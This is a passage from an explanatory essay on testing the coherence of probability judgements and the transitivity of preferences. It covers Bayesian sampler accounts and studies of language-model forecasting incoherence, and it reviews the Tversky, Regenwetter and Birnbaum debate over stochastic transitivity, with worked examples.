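This pulls every judgement toward 0.5. Now suppose that someone estimates the probabilities of "*A* and *B*", "*A* and not *B*" and *A* itself, using new samples each time. The underlying probabilities of the first two add up to the third. The average estimates do not, because the left side of the sum has two helpings of β and the right side has one:

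$$E[\hat{P}(A \wedge B)] + E[\hat{P}(A \wedge \neg B)] - E[\hat{P}(A)] = \frac{\beta}{N + 2\beta}.$$

With ten samples and a prior weight of 1, the gap is 1/12, or 0.083. Suppose a resident's underlying probability that the council will approve the bridge is 0.60, with 0.45 for approving it and finishing it by 2030 and 0.15 for approving it but not finishing it by then. The resident's estimates will average 0.458 and 0.208 for the two parts, which sum to 0.667, but 0.583 for approval overall. Averaging a thousand repetitions would not remove this gap, because every answer has the same bias toward 0.5.

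The gap shrinks as the resident draws more samples, from a third with one sample to about 0.01 with a hundred. It also depends on the prior. Zhu and colleagues fitted a prior weight of 0.27 to the probabilities expressed by English phrases such as "fair chance". With ten samples, that weight would reduce the gap to 0.026.

An examiner who compared only a claim with its negation would miss the problem. The resident's average estimates for approval and failure are 0.583 and 0.417, which sum to exactly 1, because the pull raises one by as much as it lowers the other.

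Zhu and colleagues defend the hedging because it makes the estimates more accurate. If every underlying probability is equally likely, raw frequencies from ten samples have an average squared error of 0.0167, compared with 0.0139 for the hedged estimates. This seems to conflict with Joyce's result that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones with a better Brier score whatever happens. In the resident's case, lowering the two parts by 0.028 each and raising the whole by 0.028 would be such an improvement. But the resident would need all three estimates to make it. Someone who answers one question at a time, with new samples for each, does not have them, and neither does a language model answering in separate conversations.

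The model can also explain the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "*A* and *B*" more probable than *A* alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may draw fewer samples for a conjunction because each sample takes more work to check. Suppose the underlying probability is 0.10 for *A* and 0.08 for the conjunction. The average estimate is then 0.167 for *A* with ten samples and 0.22 for the conjunction with four.

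Costello and Watts had already explained the same averages by faulty memory. They proposed that people misread each remembered case with some probability *d*, so that a failure sometimes counts as a success and vice versa. Zhu and colleagues show that this gives the same average estimates for single events as the Bayesian sampler when *d* equals β/(*N* + 2β), here 1/12. The two accounts make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a day is icy given that it is frosty. In two experiments, the Bayesian sampler better predicted people's average answers to questions about conditional probabilities. Repeating the question doesn't remove the noise from misreading, because misreading pushes answers toward the middle instead of scattering them evenly around the right value.

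A persistent gap therefore shows that the stated numbers are incoherent, but not that the beliefs behind them are. To show that the beliefs are incoherent too, an examiner has to rule out the possibility that the model converts coherent beliefs into numbers in a biased way.

### The same pattern in language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found this pattern in language models too. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics. For each pair, they asked separately about each event and about combinations such as "*A* and *B*" and "*A* or *B*". They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero.

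The Bayesian sampler predicts which sums will fail. Each positive term adds β/(*N* + 2β) to the average and each negative term subtracts it, so what matters is how many more positive terms there are than negative ones:

| Sum that should be zero | Extra positive terms | Average with ten samples and a prior weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A* or *B*) | 0 | 0 |
| P(*A*) + P(*B* and not *A*) − P(*A* or *B*) | 1 | 0.083 |
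| P(*A* and *B*) + P(*A* and not *B*) + P(*B* and not *A*) − P(*A* or *B*) | 2 | 0.167 |

All four models followed this pattern, as people do. The deviations were smaller in the larger model of each family, but no model was fully coherent. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated each question five times, answers near 0.5 varied more than answers near 0 or 1, as the sampler also predicts.

Neither finding shows that the models draw samples internally. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a model that answered 0.5 to every question would give sums of 0, 0.5 and 1, which are in the same proportions. Anything that pulls answers toward 0.5 would have this effect, including a habit of hedging learned from people's writing. Answers near 0 or 1 also have less room to vary. Zhu and Griffiths say that their data cannot distinguish the Bayesian sampler from the faulty-memory account. They favor the sampler because,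 under some assumptions, predicting the next word is mathematically similar to Bayesian inference.

These models are old, and newer ones may do better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) mentions a study in which the violation rate was 18.8% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for people.

A recent experiment allows a stricter check of the sampler. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a model that answers a question with a probability instead of text. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, only one of which applied. For instance, one sentence might follow from another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked Jev separately whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. However Jev divides probability among the labels, coherent answers to the three questions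 about whether a label applies must average one third, and answers to the other questions must average two thirds.

The Bayesian sampler matches Jev's answers to the single-label questions if it has a prior weight of 1 and draws five samples. The other two rows test whether the same settings work elsewhere:

| Question | Coherent average | Sampler with five samples | Jev's average |
|---|---|---|---|
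| Is it *X*? | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.380 |
| Is it *Y* or *Z*? | 0.667 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
| Is it not *X*? | 0.667 | 0.619 | 0.674 |

The sampler does well on "*Y* or *Z*" and badly on "not *X*", although both describe the same event. A general pull toward 0.5 can't explain why the two wordings get different answers. Jev's three single-label probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. Its probabilities for a label and its negation summed to 1.054, while the sampler predicts exactly 1 for that sum.

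Li and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B the same questions. Its token probabilities for a label and its negation summed to 0.736 on average, but the probabilities it wrote out summed to 1.054. Because one sum is below 1 and the other is above it, an examiner who used only one of these readouts would get the direction of the error wrong for the other.

### Splitting a gap into noise and a persistent part

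Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests a rule that many reasoning systems depend on, the law of total probability. To find the probability of *X*, a forecaster can consider each state *z* that some hidden fact might be in, and add up the results:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

Potash's interest comes from a proposed system called Scientist AI, from the research organization LawZero, which is meant to combine probabilities in this way.

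In one of the test items, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt lists how often each source has been right before, and the hidden fact is whether one of them, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful. From the information given, the *Gazette* is careful with probability 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

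$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

Potash asks a model for each of these five probabilities in a separate conversation, so no answer can influence another. The gap is the difference between the direct answer and the probability implied by the parts, measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If a model's parts combine to 0.307 but its direct answer is 0.35, the gap is 0.20. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

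The other items cover machine faults, tables of counts, and claims about invented people and companies that take several steps to check. Some prompts give every number, while others use words such as "usually". Since the right answers are known, Potash can measure accuracy as well as coherence.

To separate noise from persistent incoherence, Potash asks some questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Each observed gap *r* for item *i* and wording *k* is treated as a fixed gap μ for the item plus a random error *e*:

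$$r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik}.$$

The variance of an item's gaps across the three wordings, averaged over the *n* items, estimates the variance of the noise, σ². Averaging three gaps reduces the noise but leaves a variance of σ²/3, so Potash subtracts that amount:

$$\text{persistent gap}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar{r}_i^{\,2} - \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2}{3}.$$

Here *r̄* is an item's average gap over the three wordings. If the result is negative, Potash sets it to zero.

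In an invented example, one model has gaps of 0.45, 0 and −0.45 in some order on every item, and another has gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Both have an average absolute gap of 0.3. The formula gives the first model a persistent gap of 0, because its gaps cancel out, and the second a persistent gap of 0.29.

Potash's results for seven models, in log-odds, were:

| Model | Mean size of gap, one wording | Noise across wordings | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
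|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The columns aren't comparable because they use different sets of items and the last two give extra weight to large gaps. DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its mean gap because it was almost exactly right on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

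GLM and Gemini look equally incoherent in the first column. Potash concludes that GLM's incoherence is mostly instability, which averaging would reduce, while Gemini's judgements are persistently inconsistent. The evidence for Gemini's inconsistency is good, because its interval excludes zero. The difference between the models is less certain, because their intervals overlap from 0.10 to 0.25, so both could have a persistent gap of 0.2. The estimates rest on 83 sets of questions, and even after averaging over three wordings, GLM's noise is about 0.31, nearly three times its estimated persistent gap.

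The estimate is also biased upward because negative results become zero, so a perfectly coherent model will sometimes score above zero by luck but never below it. Potash therefore relies on whether the interval excludes zero. By that standard, GPT-6.1 Sol has a tiny but persistent gap of about two percentage points, while the test detected no persistent gap for Claude Opus 5.5.

For most of the models, the persistent gaps differed from item to item and had little common direction, so no fixed correction would remove them. This counts against the Bayesian sampler as an explanation. For the textile plant, a sampler with ten samples and a prior weight of 1 would produce an average direct answer of 0.339 and parts that combine to about 0.330, a gap of only 0.04. In the simple version of the sampler, drawing fewer samples can change the size of the gap on such an item but not its direction. Yet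 Claude Haiku's direct answers averaged 0.14 above the combined parts, and Gemini's averaged 0.11 below them on the same items.

When the prompts for the synthetic items stated every number, the average gap was at most 0.055 for every model. It was much larger for claims that took several steps to check and came with only verbal evidence, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The models usually passed simpler tests. Their probabilities for the states of the hidden fact typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, so checking only that sum would have revealed almost no problems.

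Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. When a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its gap was no smaller.

Direct answers with large gaps were less accurate. Their error at gaps above 0.5 was 2.2 to 4.8 times their error at gaps of at most 0.1, depending on the model. Part of this is arithmetic, since two estimates of the same probability can't both be right if they are far apart. A large gap doesn't show which estimate is more accurate. When the gap was large, the combined parts were closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% of the time for Haiku.

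### What counts as repeating a question

Potash asked each wording once, so the noise in the table mixes the randomness of individual runs with the effects of wording. Repeating one wording many times would average out the randomness but keep the effect of that wording. Suppose a model's credences about the bridge always sum to 1.06 under one wording and 0.94 under another. Repeating either wording will show a persistent error of 0.06, while averaging over both will show none. The error is persistent for residents who all click the same button on the council's website, because the wording is always the same, but it is closer to noise if residents type their own questions.

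To measure only the randomness between identical requests, Li and colleagues sent Jev every question twice. They used the differences between its answers to estimate that a coherent model with the same randomness would give probabilities for a label and its negation that missed a sum of 1 by 0.013. Jev's probabilities missed by 0.064 on average, about five times as much. Averaging the two answers to each question reduced this only to 0.063. If the whole gap had been independent random error, averaging would have cut it to about 0.045.

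So Jev's incoherence was not due to randomness between runs, but some of it may be due to wording. Li and colleagues used one phrasing for each question, and they cite an earlier test of Jev in which negation errors were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. In their own data, Jev's probabilities for "not *X*" and "*Y* or *Z*" differed by 0.060 on average. Examiners should therefore report how often they repeated each question and how many wordings they used.

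### Incoherence as a guaranteed profit

A single sum or identity can miss incoherence elsewhere in a set of forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar instead search all the bets that someone could make at a model's stated probabilities and find the largest profit that is certain. Let *p* be the stated probability of event *i*, and let *b* be the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. *M* is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it does not. The measure is

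$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

The inner part is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the bettor chooses the stakes to maximize it. Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could increase any guaranteed profit indefinitely by betting more.

In the stock-return example from the first section, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges and 0.8167 to the combined range. Trading one ticket of each kind earns 3.34 cents. A bettor limited to total stakes of one dollar can trade a third of each ticket, so the measure is 0.0111.

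The same number measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Raising the two smaller probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the larger one by 0.0111 makes them add up, and no smaller adjustment would. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the guaranteed profit always equals the smallest *x* such that changing each probability by at most *x* can make the whole set coherent. For the bridge credences of 0.70 and 0.40, the guaranteed profit is 0.05.

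Andrews and Sarkar gave models the past 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about 14 events, such as the next return falling in a given range. They asked each question in a separate session and repeated the test for 100 combinations of stock and day. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the fifteen models, had an average score of 0.0021, or about a fifth of a percentage point. The models had to give four decimal places, so rounding could account for at most 0.00005. If the models had answered in whole percentages, rounding alone could have produced up to 0.005, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's average score.

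Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.1994. Making its forecasts coherent would typically mean moving at least one probability by about 20 percentage points. But Andrews and Sarkar asked the other fourteen models each question only once. The measure can't be negative, so random errors raise it even when they cancel out on average. Some of the difference between models may therefore be noise, although noise is unlikely to explain most of a gap as large as Mistral's.

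Adding events to a set can never lower the measure, because the bettor can ignore the new ones, so scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. To show that logical connections matter regardless of the number of events, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of the same size. Sets in which the probabilities for two stocks had to add up in one more way scored 0.00097 higher, and similar sets covering two days scored 0.0021 higher.

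### How the prompt changes coherence

Andrews and Sarkar also changed the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B while keeping the same 14 events. Adding a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent. Telling the model to count those returns itself and then apply its judgement made them much less coherent, as did adding a news headline. Naming the company made them slightly less coherent. More information can make forecasts less coherent, perhaps because the model applies it differently to each question.

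Some irrelevant remarks also increased incoherence, such as the person asking mentioning that they had had coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a remark expressing optimism about the stock and from one giving a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A remark could in principle change every forecast and leave the set coherent, but if a mention of 70% pulls every answer toward 70%, the probabilities of an event and its complement will sum to more than 1.

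GPT-OSS-120B rarely changed its answers between passes, so its incoherence under one prompt was almost entirely persistent. But a remark about coffee in the prompt could change how incoherent it was. A score therefore describes the model together with the prompt, which complicates any verdict on the model itself.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced it, but asking about two less closely related events together increased it. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference using questions about future events, such as whether a film would get a rating of 95% or higher. They tested three models. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, the forecasts were open to a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for almost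 every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4.

Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a common representation to draw on across conversations. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish because a count of Dutch books doesn't show how large the gaps were or whether they would persist if the questions were repeated. A model can also easily be coherent within a conversation without having good beliefs. If it has written 60% for approval, it can subtract that from 100 to get the probability of failure, whether or not 60% was a sensible forecast.

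An examiner should ask the questions together if one user will read all the forecasts in one report. If different users will ask them, or software will combine answers from separate calls, the examiner should ask them separately.

### Why averaging stated probabilities usually helps

Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers to each question and computed the guaranteed profit from the averages. Incoherence fell only modestly, because most answers were identical and there was little noise to remove.

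It could not have risen above the average score of the single runs. To see why, take two runs in which a model states probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the same events, and let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the nearest coherent sets. The average of *q*₁ and *q*₂ is also coherent, because an even mixture of two probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. Mathematicians call a set with this property convex. For each event, the distance between the averages is at most the average of the distances:

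$$\left|\frac{p_1 + p_2}{2} - \frac{q_1 + q_2}{2}\right| \le \frac{|p_1 - q_1| + |p_2 - q_2|}{2}.$$

The nearest coherent set is therefore at least that close to the averaged forecasts. The same argument works for any number of runs.

Suppose a model gives the bridge's approval and failure probabilities as 0.60 and 0.50 in one run, and 0.55 and 0.35 in the next. Each run is 0.05 from coherence, in opposite directions, and the averages of 0.575 and 0.425 sum to 1. If the second run had given 0.65 and 0.45, both runs would have summed to 1.10, and so would their averages. An examiner who instead computes a profit for each run and then averages the profits gets 0.05 in both cases and cannot tell noise from a persistent error.

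The guarantee does not cover medians or majority votes, and the averaged forecasts may still be less coherent than the best single run. It also fails for conditional probabilities, including those in Potash's test. For example, suppose that in one run a model gives a source a 0.8 chance of being careful, and gives a plant a 0.9 chance of closing if the source is careful and 0.1 if it is careless. In another run, it changes these to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. Both runs imply a 0.74 chance of closing, so a direct answer of 0.74 is coherent in each. But the three averaged probabilities are all 0.5 and imply a 0.5 chance of closing, while the average direct answer is still 0.74, so averaging two coherent runs has created a gap of 0.24. This example needs large, opposite changes that occur together. When separate calls vary slightly and independently, averaging should usually reduce the gap in Potash's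 test too.

### When the incoherent answer is the better one

Reducing incoherence does not always make forecasts more useful. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) studied how models revise their probabilities when they get new evidence. According to Filbry and colleagues, they compared a model's revised probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own earlier answers. Some ways of presenting the evidence led to nearly Bayesian revisions, while others led to revisions that seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule-of-thumb revisions often did better on the final task than an exact Bayesian calculation.

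Suppose a model gives the bridge a 50% chance of approval. It also says that a favorable budget report is 80% likely if the council will approve the bridge and 20% likely if it won't. After a favorable report, Bayes' rule requires the model to raise its forecast to 80%. If it writes 70%, its answers are inconsistent, and asking again may not change that. But if the true figures for the report are 70% and 30%, then 70% is the right forecast, and raising it to 80% to match the model's other answers would make it less accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude something similar from their results, that the models' assumptions about how evidence relates to the world are wrong and exact calculation carries those errors into the answer. An examiner can still report the inconsistency, but should check the forecast against outcomes before recommending a correction.

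## Telling variable choices from inconsistent preferences

Suppose the council has three designs for its bridge, A, B and C, and a resident asks a model to compare them two at a time in separate conversations. The model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. It may have cyclic preferences, which would violate transitivity. Or it may have a transitive ranking in each conversation, but one that can change between conversations. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models, because people also sometimes choose differently when asked the same question twice.

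### Tversky's gambles

A sensible decision rule can produce cyclic preferences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagined an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer takes the brighter of two candidates if their IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise takes the more experienced one. Suppose X has a score of 120 and six years' experience, Y has 122 and four years, and Z has 124 and two years. The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z for their greater experience, but prefers Z to X because Z's score is 4 points higher.

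To see whether people choose like this, Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents from each gamble to the next. Participants saw the chance only as the black part of a disc, so they could not calculate exactly what a gamble was worth. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighboring gambles and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern then compared every pair 20 times over five weeks.

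One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighboring options, but chose the smallest prize over the largest 85% of the time. Another student described following almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

Since the students' choices varied, Tversky needed a version of transitivity for probabilities. Write *P*(AB) for the probability of choosing A over B, and suppose that *P*(AB) and *P*(BC) are both at least a half. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires

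$$P(AC) \ge \tfrac{1}{2},$$

while strong stochastic transitivity requires

$$P(AC) \ge \max\big(P(AB),\,P(BC)\big).$$

A moderate version uses the smaller of the two probabilities instead of the larger. Biologists use these conditions too. For example, *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* applies all three to worms choosing between odors.

Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. Tversky argued that variation in choices alone could not explain such violations, because the condition already allows for it.

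### Consistent rankings that add up to a cycle

Four decades later, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, disputed this conclusion with a story about a student and his adviser. They meet three times a week, and each time the student offers a choice of two places. The adviser chooses the alumni center (A) over the library (B) two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop (C) two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time. The student concludes that she is irrational. In fact she always picks the place nearer to her classroom, and she teaches in a different building each day:

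| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

Distances cannot form a cycle, so her preferences are transitive on each day. Her choices break weak stochastic transitivity only because the student combines her choices from different days. Condorcet showed in 1785 that the same thing can happen in elections. Three voters with these three rankings would produce a majority for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A.

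Regenwetter and colleagues therefore treat each choice as coming from one of several consistent rankings, picked at random. In this mixture of orderings, the probability of choosing A over B is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B:

$$P(AB) = \sum_{\text{rankings with } A \text{ above } B} P(\text{ranking}).$$

The model allows any probabilities for the rankings, but it still rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose a second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. This adviser looks more rational than the first and satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B. Each of those happens only 10% of the time, so C can be above A at most 20% of the time, and this adviser picks C over A 30% of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce these choices.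 The general rule is the triangle inequality,

$$P(AB) + P(BC) - P(AC) \le 1,$$

which must hold however the options are labeled. The first adviser's probabilities give exactly 1, and the second's give 1.1.

With up to five options, the triangle inequalities are a complete test, because any set of probabilities that satisfies them matches some mixture of rankings. A complete test needs 910 inequalities for six options and 87,472 for seven, according to a companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010).

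Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's data. Six of the eight students had choice proportions that violated a triangle inequality, but only one did so significantly, even though Tversky had selected them for signs of intransitivity. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. Of the 54 sets of choices, two violated the model significantly, both from the same student. A test with a 5% rate of false alarms would produce two or three by chance. The test was sensitive enough to find violations, since it rejected the model 77% of the time in simulations with choice probabilities picked at random from outside the model.

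Counting cycles would have led to different conclusions. One student produced 55 cyclic triples out of a possible 100 with one set of gambles and still fitted the model well, while the two sets of choices that violated it contained only 29 and 46. A count can also exaggerate a small flaw. Suppose someone prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with a single exception. If they prefer 0 to 2, their choices contain one cyclic triple, but if they instead prefer 0 to 101, their choices contain 100, because every number in between completes a cycle.

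Researchers have since used the mixture model to separate changeable preferences from incoherent ones. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports a test of whether the choices of patients with damage to part of the front of the brain satisfied the triangle inequalities. The patients chose among five items, with 15 choices for each pair.

### The same proportions from opposite patterns

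Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that weak stochastic transitivity was a bad test but argued that the triangle inequality had the same weakness. Both use only the proportion of times a person chose each option. Birnbaum invented two people who make all three comparisons among A, B and C in each of 100 blocks of trials:

| Choices within one block | First person | Second person |
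|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 33 blocks | 0 |
| B over C, C over A, B over A | 34 blocks | 0 |
| C over A, A over B, C over B | 33 blocks | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A (a cycle) | 0 | 66 blocks |
| B over A, C over B, A over C (a cycle) | 0 | 34 blocks |
| **Proportion choosing A over B** | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| **Proportion choosing B over C** | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| **Proportion choosing A over C** | 0.33 | 0.34 |

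The first person is transitive in every block and the second in none, yet their choice proportions are almost identical. Both violate weak stochastic transitivity, because they choose A over C only about a third of the time, but both satisfy the triangle inequality. The sum is 0.66 + 0.67 − 0.33 = 1.00 for the first person and 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98 for the second.

Choice proportions cannot show whether a person's preferences are consistent at any one time. If the proportions satisfy the triangle inequality, a mixture of consistent rankings could have produced them, but this doesn't prove that one did. Birnbaum concluded that researchers should record which choices occur together in each block. This is no longer possible for Tversky's students because the surviving data do not include the separate blocks.

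### True preferences with random errors

Birnbaum also wanted to allow for mistakes. A person who lifts a 100-gram gold coin and a 105-gram gold coin once each will judge the lighter one heavier about 20% of the time, but this doesn't mean the person prefers less gold. People comparing gambles can also misread a prize, forget one gamble while considering the other, or press the wrong button.

In Birnbaum's true-and-error model, a person has fixed preferences within a block of trials but makes random errors, independently on each choice. The true preferences may be cyclic, and they may change from one block to the next. Asking the same question twice in each block reveals how often the person errs. If the error rate is *e* and the person truly prefers a safe gamble to a risky one in a share *p* of blocks, the probability of choosing the safe gamble both times is

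$$p\,(1-e)^2 + (1-p)\,e^2,$$

and the probability of giving two different answers is

$$2e(1-e).$$

The second formula does not contain *p*, so a researcher can estimate the error rate without knowing what the person prefers. Suppose one gamble is better than another in every way, and a person gives two different answers in 18% of blocks. The error rate is then 10%, so the researcher should expect the person to choose the worse gamble about that often even if they never prefer it. The mixture of orderings does not allow for errors, so under that model each of those choices reflects a real preference.

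Errors also produce cycles. A person who always ranks A above B above C and errs on 10% of choices will show the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in 8.1% of blocks of three choices (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and the reverse cycle in another 0.9%. To test for truly cyclic preferences, a researcher must check whether cycles are more common than the person's error rate can explain.

In another of Birnbaum's invented examples, the patterns point to cyclic preferences even though the choice proportions satisfy the triangle inequality. Over 200 blocks, a person chooses A over B 79.5% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 59.5% of the time. All three choices occur together in 71 blocks, but the best-fitting model with independent choices predicts only 55. Birnbaum fit the data almost perfectly with a model in which the person's true preferences were cyclic in 66% of blocks and transitive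 in the rest, with error rates of about 20%. No mixture of transitive preferences with errors came close.

People also repeat their choices more often than they would if each choice were independent. In an experiment that Birnbaum reanalyzed, 327 people saw each of ten pairs of gambles twice. For one pair, about 66% of all choices were for the safer gamble. If repeated choices were independent, about 146 people would have changed their answer the second time, but only 71 did. The true-and-error model fitted the data for all ten pairs, and independence failed for all ten. Differences between people would produce the same pattern in pooled data, so this comparison does not show that any one person's choices are dependent. Birnbaum therefore examined individual data from 18 students tested by Regenwetter and colleagues. For 15 of them, rounds of choices close together in time were more alike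 than rounds far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted.

One student stood out for usually choosing in a cycle: C over B 80% of the time, D over C 85%, E over D 90% and B over E 80%. All four choices occurred together in 12 of the 20 rounds. If each choice had independently followed a ranking drawn from a mixture of consistent rankings, the probability of that cycle would be at most 0.316 in each round, and it would occur in 12 or more of the 20 rounds less than 1% of the time. Birnbaum was cautious about this result because there were five ways to pick four gambles out of five. The test that Regenwetter and colleagues used had found no significant violation for this student.

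Despite the dispute over method, Birnbaum agreed that there was little evidence of the cycles Tversky had reported. In the experiment with 327 people, the true-and-error model estimated that about 1% had truly cyclic preferences among three gambles. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many people who violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way their version of Tversky's theory predicts. Violations that match a theory's predictions are better evidence of inconsistent preferences than a high count of cycles, though a mixture of rankings could still account for some of them.

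### The case for using proportions

*Reply* (Cha, Choi, Regenwetter and colleagues, 2013) argues that Birnbaum confused the model with the statistical test. The triangle inequality does not require choices to be independent or preferences to stay the same. If a person follows one mixture of rankings in the morning and another in the afternoon, the proportions for the whole day still come from a mixture of rankings. Only the statistical test, which checks whether a violation is larger than chance would produce, assumes independence.

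They also checked that assumption by comparing, for each student and pair of gambles, the number of times the answer switched from one presentation to the next with the number that independence predicts. Only about 3% of 540 such checks failed, which is no more than chance would produce. With 20 presentations per pair, though, these checks could easily miss a slow drift. They criticized Birnbaum's later tests of independence because nobody knew how often those tests gave false alarms.

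Their main objection to the true-and-error model is that the researcher decides where one block ends and the next begins. The person making the choices doesn't know where these boundaries are, so there is no reason for their preferences to change only there. In the experiment with 18 students, some pairs appeared a second time before others had appeared once. Without fixed blocks, a model that lets true preferences change at any moment can fit any data.

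Patterns also require far more data than proportions. Five gambles make ten pairs, and ten two-way choices can form 1,024 patterns, so nearly all of them would never appear in 20 rounds. Regenwetter and colleagues also found it unsatisfying to blame errors when a person picks each option about half the time. For instance, if we assumed that the adviser had one fixed set of preferences and erred less than half the time, we would have to conclude that her true preferences were cyclic and that a third of her choices were mistakes.

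These arguments support using the triangle inequality to find violations, but they do not help with Birnbaum's second person, who passes the test despite never having consistent preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues admit that some mixture of cyclic preferences might also explain their data. They prefer a model of consistent rankings because it is simple, rules out most possible choice probabilities, and fits nearly everything they tested.

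### Two meanings of "random utility"

Some researchers call the mixture of orderings a random utility model, but economists often use that name for something much more restrictive. In the general sense, the value a person places on each option can vary in any way from one moment to the next, and the person chooses whichever option has the higher value at the time. The 2010 companion paper explains that this is equivalent to a mixture of orderings, provided there are no ties. The adviser is an example, because the value of each meeting place depends on the day.

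In the narrower sense, each option has a fixed utility, *u*, and random noise is added at each choice. If the noise is independent and equally spread for every option, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the utilities:

$$P(AB) = F(u_A - u_B),$$

where *F* is an increasing function. If A is worth more than B and B more than C, the difference between A and C is larger than either of the others. *P*(AC) must then be the largest of the three probabilities, which is strong stochastic transitivity. For example, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and the common logistic form of *F*, the person chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time.

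Data can violate strong stochastic transitivity when researchers pool people with different tastes. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If everyone shared the same utilities, the last figure should be at least 84%. Differences in taste are enough to explain why it is lower, though the difficulty of comparing chocolate with fruit could also lower it. Si gives an example of a population that would produce these percentages even if each person's ranking never changed: 58% rank them KitKat, M&M's, fruit; 23% rank them fruit, KitKat, M&M's; 16% rank them fruit, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% rank them KitKat, fruit, M&M's.

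| Example | P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utilities with noise | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
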